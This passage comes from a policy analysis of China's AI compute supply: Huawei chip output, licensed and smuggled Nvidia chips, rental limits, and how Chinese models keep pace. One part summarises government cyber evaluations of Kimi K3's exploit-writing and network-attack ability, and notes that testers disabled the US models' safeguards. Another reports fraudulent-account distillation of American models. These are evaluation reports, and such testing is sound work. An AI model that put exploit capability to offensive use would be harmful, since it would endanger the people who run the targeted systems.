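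The claim is therefore plausible, but Meituan hasn't published the efficiency or failure rate, so outsiders can't check whether the run was as smooth as it says. If the account is accurate, a Chinese company can now do what DeepSeek failed to do with R2, at least with a model designed around the hardware. Meituan arranged its chips in groups of up to 48 machines with fast internal links, and says this raised training speed by about 30%.

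Larger runs would be slow but possible. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 probably took slightly more than twice LongCat's compute. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to repeat its pre-training, and possibly as many as 146 if the cluster often failed. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. The developer would also need the cluster for months of experiments before the final run, and a shortage of chips may hurt most at that stage.

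### How large China's clusters are

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it held 81,000 H100e in November 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025, on 170 MW of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI based the estimate partly on satellite images, which show how much cooling equipment each building has and whether the fans are turning. The site has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

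Horinger mostly uses older 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI expects another building to bring the site's computing power to the equivalent of about 104,000 H100s around the end of 2026. The building after that, due in early 2028, should add Ascend 950s equivalent to about 37,000 H100s and use 135 MW, which is little more than half the rated compute per megawatt of the existing buildings. But Cunningham estimates that when serving models, the 950DT uses only about a third as much energy per token as the 910C, and about as much as a GB300. The two estimates measure different things, and the 950DT's faster memory helps with serving, but it is still quite uncertain how efficient the new chips will be.

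Huawei (2026) says it is already deploying a much larger cluster, with 256,000 Ascend 950 cards. When complete, it would have about 130,000 H100e. If the cards are 950DTs, the cluster would use about 80% of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, including those made with smuggled memory. Huawei hasn't said how many of the cards are running, and it is unlikely to finish the cluster this year unless most other customers wait for their cards.

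## Foreign chips that reach China

To supplement what Huawei and other domestic designers can supply, Chinese companies buy foreign chips under American licences, import them illegally, and rent time on chips in other countries. Renting may be the largest channel, but the data on it are the weakest. Licensed sales are the best documented, and they have brought in few chips since mid-2025, mainly because Beijing has kept most of the licensed chips out.

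### Licensed sales, from the H20 to the H200

Nvidia's main product for China in 2024 was the H20, a chip slow enough to comply with American export limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for the H20 too, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That was roughly 1.5 million chips, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 Nvidia H100s. The United States reversed its decision in July 2025, but China then restricted imports itself, and sales did not recover.

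In December 2025, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the Trump administration said it would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. It did so partly because it was concerned that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and faster memory, so it counts as one H100e. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cut the performance gap between the chips China could buy and controlled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

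The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the new policy on 15 January, and officials began to consider applications case by case. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), sellers must identify the final users, prevent unauthorised remote access and certify that the exports won't materially delay American orders. Total shipments to China can't exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to American users. Nvidia had to route the chips from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

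For months, Nvidia shipped no H200 chips to China, although it had orders. Tom's Hardware attributes this to contradictory rules. The US required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that by July 2026 more Chinese buyers had American licences, but deliveries were still negligible. Beijing then began issuing import licences case by case, and the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that each company's American licence probably covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

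US approvals far exceeded these deliveries. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba and 43,000 to Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would roughly match the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped".

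Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The $2.4 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H200s at about $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI's figures imply for an H100. Several large Chinese internet companies had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each.

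About 600,000 more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have probably already cleared American export controls. At the same price, they would have cost about $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion of sales unless Nvidia recorded much of the revenue in other quarters or had not yet sold all the chips.

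### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. Nobody has counted these chips, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on evidence about chips that left legitimate supply chains and dealers who sold them in China.

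For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. It assumes that about a quarter of the diversion has been discovered, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, a range that can change the estimate eightfold. Epoch AI chose its central value partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. The median by this method is 530,000 H100e.

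The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two estimates to get its headline figure, giving more weight to the first. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. The narrower range would be reasonable if the estimates were independent, but they share some cases.

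Epoch AI also compares its figures with two earlier ones, from the Washington think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The brackets hold 90% ranges:

| Smuggled compute (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

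The rough agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS. All the estimates also rely heavily on journalism. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites six news outlets that independently found large-scale smuggling, with totals for 2024 ranging from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips.

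Two cases make up almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The indictment explicitly says that servers worth $510 million reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's list includes the missing 50,000, but its model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total would fall by about 40%. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

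Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China, but he changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, a customer of Nvidia. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control where its chips go after they enter the supply chain.

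His testimony makes it harder to dispute that smuggling happens, but he gave no total. The committee's investigation may produce better evidence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Customs data are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone discovering a case. Epoch AI found a gap of about $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, that amount would buy about 180,000 H100e, or just over a quarter of the median estimate. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, because customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next. A Malaysian server that travels through a third country might therefore appear only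 in the Chinese figures.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, says its findings almost certainly understate the flow of chips into China, because it searched six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. Later reports of more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips in China also suggest that the true figure is above Epoch AI's median estimate, at least by late 2026.

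Tighter controls can increase smuggling. During the about three months in 2025 when the US blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, dealers reportedly sold more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips there, many of them from the much faster Blackwell generation. Grey-market demand seems to have eased when the US lifted the restriction.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also train or run its models in a foreign data centre. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed this unless the customer was under sanctions or the work was for a prohibited use such as weapons. Cloud companies don't publish how much compute their Chinese customers use.

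*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e from American cloud companies. These companies have about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e, and the upper figure is the most that could be left for Chinese customers after American AI developers have taken their share. China very probably rents far less, since 9 million H100e would be more than four times all the compute inside the country at the end of 2025. Even the lower figure is slightly above the median estimate for smuggled compute.

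Financial forecasts also suggest that renting is important. The investment bank Jefferies expects new American limits on renting to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At $40,000 for a B300, which is rated at about 2.5 H100e, that would buy 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e. This estimate is probably too high for Chinese rentals alone, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and the limits also affect other customers. But even a quarter of it would roughly equal Huawei's output in 2026.

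The new limits took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says they are meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the controls on shipments. A licence is now needed to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across all the chips that serve such customers. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

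760 H100s are enough to serve a modest product but far too few to train a leading model. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would take more than a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations in Meituan's training run for LongCat 2.0. A developer could rent chips at several data centres and stay below the limit at each, but the rule counts data centres as one if they are networked to work as a unit.

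Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It applies in Europe too, where Moonshot had reportedly been looking for Nvidia chips to rent.

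The limits could greatly affect training. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which Chinese companies can't legally import. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, developers will have to replace that compute with Huawei chips, smuggled chips or very small rentals. It is too early to tell how many foreign operators will comply or get licences.

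### Does selling chips help China more than it hurts Huawei?

When Washington approved H200 sales, McGuire argued against them in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating.

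For the calculation, McGuire generously assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. By Epoch AI's newer, lower estimates, 3 million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's total output in 2026, and more than three times what it could make with Chinese memory in 2028.

Huang argues that refusing to sell gives Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies would have to buy Huawei's chips, the revenue would pay for better ones, and Huawei's software would improve as more developers used it. In his view, the United States also loses sales and the influence that comes from Chinese developers depending on Nvidia's platform. In April he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country", and he has said the export policy has largely backfired.

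Nvidia had 66% of Chinese AI chip sales in 2024, but by spring 2026 Huang put its share at zero. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 so that Huawei could optimise its chips for the model, but didn't offer the same access to Nvidia or AMD.

Beijing's refusal to import more H200s is a problem for both arguments. McGuire thought China had almost certainly rejected the H20 as a negotiating tactic. Washington then approved the H200, a much better chip, but Beijing still kept most H200s out. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but the H200s in Hong Kong would have given China the equivalent of about two thirds of Huawei's annual output. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips.

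If Feldgoise is right, the Chinese government would have protected Huawei's market in 2026 whatever the US did, and American approval was never going to restore Nvidia's old share. Huang could reply that China turned away from Nvidia because the earlier controls had shown how easily the US could cut off supplies. The controls probably did make China more determined to become self-sufficient in chips, but that was already a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015.

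Huawei's production also offers little evidence that denying China Nvidia chips has quickly strengthened its domestic supply. Huawei can't meet existing demand because memory, and perhaps wafers, limit its output. Extra orders mostly raise prices, and the 950PR has reportedly become about 20% more expensive. H200s sold to China in 2026 would therefore have added to China's supply while replacing very few Huawei chips.

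Huang's argument will be stronger if Chinese memory production grows as planned and Huawei has to compete for customers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Selling them those chips once Huawei has to compete could deprive it of revenue and the feedback it needs to improve its software. Selling now does less to hold Huawei back and gives China compute when its shortage is worst.

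The evidence from investment is mixed. McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. McGuire thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies can't get enough chips, but they also have less income to invest. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

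Chinese investment in chipmaking has grown quickly, and SMIC, Huawei and China's toolmakers are all expanding. Export controls have probably sped this up, but the controls on chipmaking machines and memory give China the most direct reason to build its own. If the United States allowed H200 sales but kept those controls, China would still want its own supply.

So far the controls have probably deprived China of much more compute than they have helped it make. Even if the controls were responsible for every chip Huawei makes in 2026, China would have gained 880,000 H100e, less than a third of what 3 million H200s would have provided. But the Chinese government would probably not have accepted 3 million. It kept out about 600,000 that Nvidia had ready to deliver, and so chose to accept part of China's shortage in 2026.

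## How Chinese AI models stay close with less computing power

At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about as much computing power as all of China, counting smuggled chips in China's total. Yet Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models on sale, whose developers keep the parameters private.

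### How large the gap is

Raschka used the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and it had reached 93 days when Raschka measured it. By December Anthropic was selling a newer model, Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

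On Epoch AI's capabilities index, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period was American.

The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months by comparing closed models with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open model at these tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. K3.1 Pro left the gap about the same. It did roughly as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks, according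 to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

The most detailed public test of a leading Chinese model was of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the British institute, UK AISI, and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

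The first part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a description of a flaw and tries to build a working attack that exploits the flaw. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running code of its choosing, which would let an attacker take over the target. In the second part, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

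| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws where the model ran its own code, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than the previous best open model, but it never reached the most serious stage of ExploitBench. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them than these scores suggest. The simulated network also had no defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

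### Why the number of months depends on the test

In the same month as this test, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described Kimi K3 as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on key benchmarks. Both can be right, because a model can be close to the frontier at ordinary coding and far from it at writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built furniture.

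Developers can also tune a model for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't look up. This is good evidence that public scores make open models look better than they are, though the two groups of benchmarks may also measure different skills.

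Even general benchmarks can give different estimates of how far behind a single model is. SemiAnalysis gave DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, nearly the same score as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched V3 with an older model, Claude 3 Opus, a gap of almost ten months.

Raschka's method also makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is. It dates each open model by the first closed model that equals or beats it, so an open model that falls between two closed releases gets the date of the later one. The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on another Artificial Analysis index when it came out in October (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and 11 or 12 points behind by early December (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a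 Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working two months before releasing it, Moonshot was about five months behind in December. Moonshot also has private models, so the true gap is larger only to the extent that American companies hold theirs back longer. They probably do, since they have a lead to protect and more safety testing to finish.

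### How long a delay less compute should cause

A tenfold gap in compute sounds as if it should put a developer many years behind, but less than one year is a more reasonable expectation. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the compute in leading training runs grew at a similar pace. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose those improvements are worth a factor of three each year. A developer's effective compute then grows 12-fold a year (4 × 3). One that always has a tenth of the leader's compute, but grows as fast and learns the same techniques, reaches the leader's present position once its effective compute has grown tenfold:

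log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

The factor of three is an assumption, but plenty of evidence shows that the cost of a fixed capability falls quickly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips explain little of that drop, since their value for money improves by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The Stanford figure is for running models, though, and the cost of training them may have fallen more slowly. Epoch AI has found that models small enough for a home computer match a frontier model within a year of its release.

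The falling amount of compute needed to reach a given capability therefore explains why Chinese developers are months behind instead of years, but not why they are three to seven months behind instead of 11. At the same rates, a compute gap of about fourfold would produce a seven-month delay, and a gap of less than twofold would produce a three-month delay.

### Putting scarce chips into a few training runs

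Chinese models stay close partly because the final training run of a strong model needs only a small part of a country's chips. Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 implies roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training. 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed could do that in about 12 days. China had more than 30 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI could in principle have done the same run in about eight hours. A Chinese developer therefore has enough compute for a large final run if it gives up most of the other things American companies use compute for.

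Spending figures from Denain and Wu support this. OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's, but its final training runs cost only about 15 times as much, because MiniMax spent a larger share of its compute budget on them. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on all research compute and 18 times as much on final runs, a much smaller difference. DeepSeek devotes more than 70% of its compute to training instead of serving customers, according to 张's summary of Epoch AI research, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to research in 2025.

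Chinese start-ups also work on fewer things. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot hire mostly to improve language models or build products on them. ByteDance and Alibaba, which have more money, also hire for robotics and wearable devices.

### Efficient designs and published research

Chinese developers have adopted, and often invented, designs that save compute. One is the mixture of experts, which made Meituan's LongCat 2.0 much cheaper to train. Another, DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention", compresses the intermediate results a chip stores for each conversation, so the chip can serve more users at once. DeepSeek charges low prices, yet 张 reports an estimated gross margin of 70% to 80% on access to its V4 models, partly thanks to efficient inference.

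These designs can't give China a lasting advantage, because the developers publish them. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares ten open-weight architectures from January and February 2026 alone, including American and Canadian designs as well as Chinese ones. American companies can combine the best of these ideas with their own unpublished ones and far more compute.

Publication helps followers more than leaders because it spares them failed experiments. Chinese developers learn from one another's papers and from American research. The benefit is hard to measure, but Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers work with Chinese open models at similar rates, so knowledge about these models spreads between the two countries.

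### Training on American models' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer gives a strong model many tasks, collects the model's answers and the steps it took, and trains its own model to produce similar outputs. This takes much less computing power than discovering good behaviour by trial and error, which may take many failed attempts for each success.

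Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published evidence that Chinese companies do this on a large scale. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the companies behind them. Anthropic competes with these companies, but only Anthropic can see its own traffic.

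It is less clear how much distillation improved the Chinese models. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges would total 160 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of what Meituan used to train LongCat. Distillation can't replace pre-training, but it could be very useful in the later stages, when a developer uses much smaller amounts of carefully chosen data to teach a model to reason and use tools. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot made the improvements in those later stages, without a new pre-training run.

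Kimi K3's weak exploit scores may also be a sign of distillation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. American companies' safeguards block most requests for working exploits, so a model distilled from theirs would have few examples to copy. Moonshot may also have put little effort into this skill.

In October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one Artificial Analysis index, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Distillation alone would have left Moonshot behind every model it copied, so the company must also be doing a good deal of effective work of its own. Distillation probably shortens the delay by some months, but nobody outside these companies knows how many.

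### Where the shortage still shows

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five American developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. It has no similar figures for Chinese developers.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
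| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Spending gives a rough comparison of computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with a tenth of the budget has to cut experiments most, so it tests fewer ideas, mostly at smaller scale, and has to wait for others to show which ones work. This hardly shows in its benchmark scores as long as others publish their results or sell access to their models.

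The shortage of computing power is easier to see when a model becomes popular. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Delayed releases are harder to document, since companies rarely explain why a model is late. The clearest case of a delay is DeepSeek's R2, which the company failed to train on Huawei chips.

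The gap is largest in revenue. Epoch AI found that six Chinese firms together earn a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. 张 gives the annualised figures: about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, against $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures mainly cover selling access to models, so they leave out some of what AI earns for the two companies' other businesses.

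A shortage of chips is only one reason for the low revenue. About 6% of MiniMax's app users pay, compared with 5% of ChatGPT's, but they pay less. A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8) a month, while ChatGPT's Plus plan starts at $20. Open weights also let other companies sell a developer's model. Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 and published the weights the same day. Within three weeks, 26 competitors were offering it, eight of them at lower prices, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter had fallen from 88% to 22%. Only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

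Low revenue makes it harder to buy compute later. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese investment in AI infrastructure will double to $139 billion in 2026, still only 15% to 20% of American investment. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). But investors are covering part of the shortfall. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, 20 times as much as in all of 2025. Some companies' revenue is also growing very fast, and Z.ai's rose about 20-fold over the same eight months.

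### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient and more open?

Many commentators think the shortage had a hidden benefit. Fortune (2026), for example, says Chinese companies are responding to tight capital, limited compute and small profits at home with open models and low costs. This makes sense, because companies that can't get more chips have more to gain from using each one well, and they lose less by letting others host their models if they can't serve all their users themselves.

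Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this around the main American policy decisions. They counted how often developers "forked", or copied for their own use, public software projects related to language models. Around those decisions, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around controls that directly restricted chips. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards saving compute, with more work on subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently.

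This evidence suggests a connection, but the researchers don't claim to have proved a cause. As Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek*, ChatGPT came out the month after the first broad controls, so much of what Chinese developers did next may have been a response to it. The Chinese government was already promoting open-source software before the controls, and DeepSeek's success with open models gave its competitors a commercial reason to do the same. Companies with plenty of chips also publish weights. Meta did so for years, and Amazon did in December 2026 with Ergo, which Raschka places about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

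The claim about efficiency is harder to test, because American companies don't publish how much compute their best models take to train. Prices are a poor substitute, since K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. American developers are also short of compute, so they too have strong reasons to save it. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

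The controls probably pushed Chinese research towards efficiency and gave companies another reason to publish their weights. There is no good evidence that Chinese developers now get more out of each chip than American ones do. Their openness also seems to depend partly on circumstances, and they may publish less as they get more compute and need more income. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires larger companies that sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company is reportedly asking the big American cloud companies for up to 30% of the revenue.

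### Will automated AI research make compute matter more?

So far, American developers' extra compute has given them only a small lead. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, expected closed models to pull further ahead of open models from mid-2025 because they had more compute for research and training, and was surprised that they didn't, according to 4o4-ai's summary of Lambert's predictions. Lambert also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

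Automated research could make it harder for Chinese companies to stay close with less compute. Human researchers are now one of the limits on progress, and China has many good ones. If AI systems take over most of the work of proposing, coding and analysing experiments, a company can add researchers by adding chips. A company with ten times a rival's compute could then run ten times as many AI researchers and still have more compute for their experiments.

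Copying would also become harder. The estimate of an 11-month delay assumed that followers learn every new technique as quickly as leaders. If a company's own AI finds the techniques, fewer people know about them and can take them to a competitor. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a company could prevent it by keeping its best research model private. A follower would then have to make its own discoveries with fewer AI researchers, and the delay would keep growing instead of levelling off.

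The effect may be smaller for several reasons. Ten times as many researchers don't make ten times as many discoveries if they duplicate each other's work or wait for the same long training runs. Followers can also automate research, using models only months behind the leaders'. And leaders still have to sell their models to pay for their chips, which exposes the models' outputs to copying.

Closed developers may gain a related advantage sooner. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that they could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users. A developer needs enough computing power to serve users before it can learn from them, and if it publishes its weights, much of that feedback goes to other companies.

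## Data centres and electricity in the EU

Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, even though European companies can order as many Nvidia chips as they can pay for. Before ordering chips, a data centre operator needs customers to rent them and a site with enough electricity to run them. Both are in short supply in the EU, and the shortage of customers looks like the harder problem.

### What an operator needs before it buys chips

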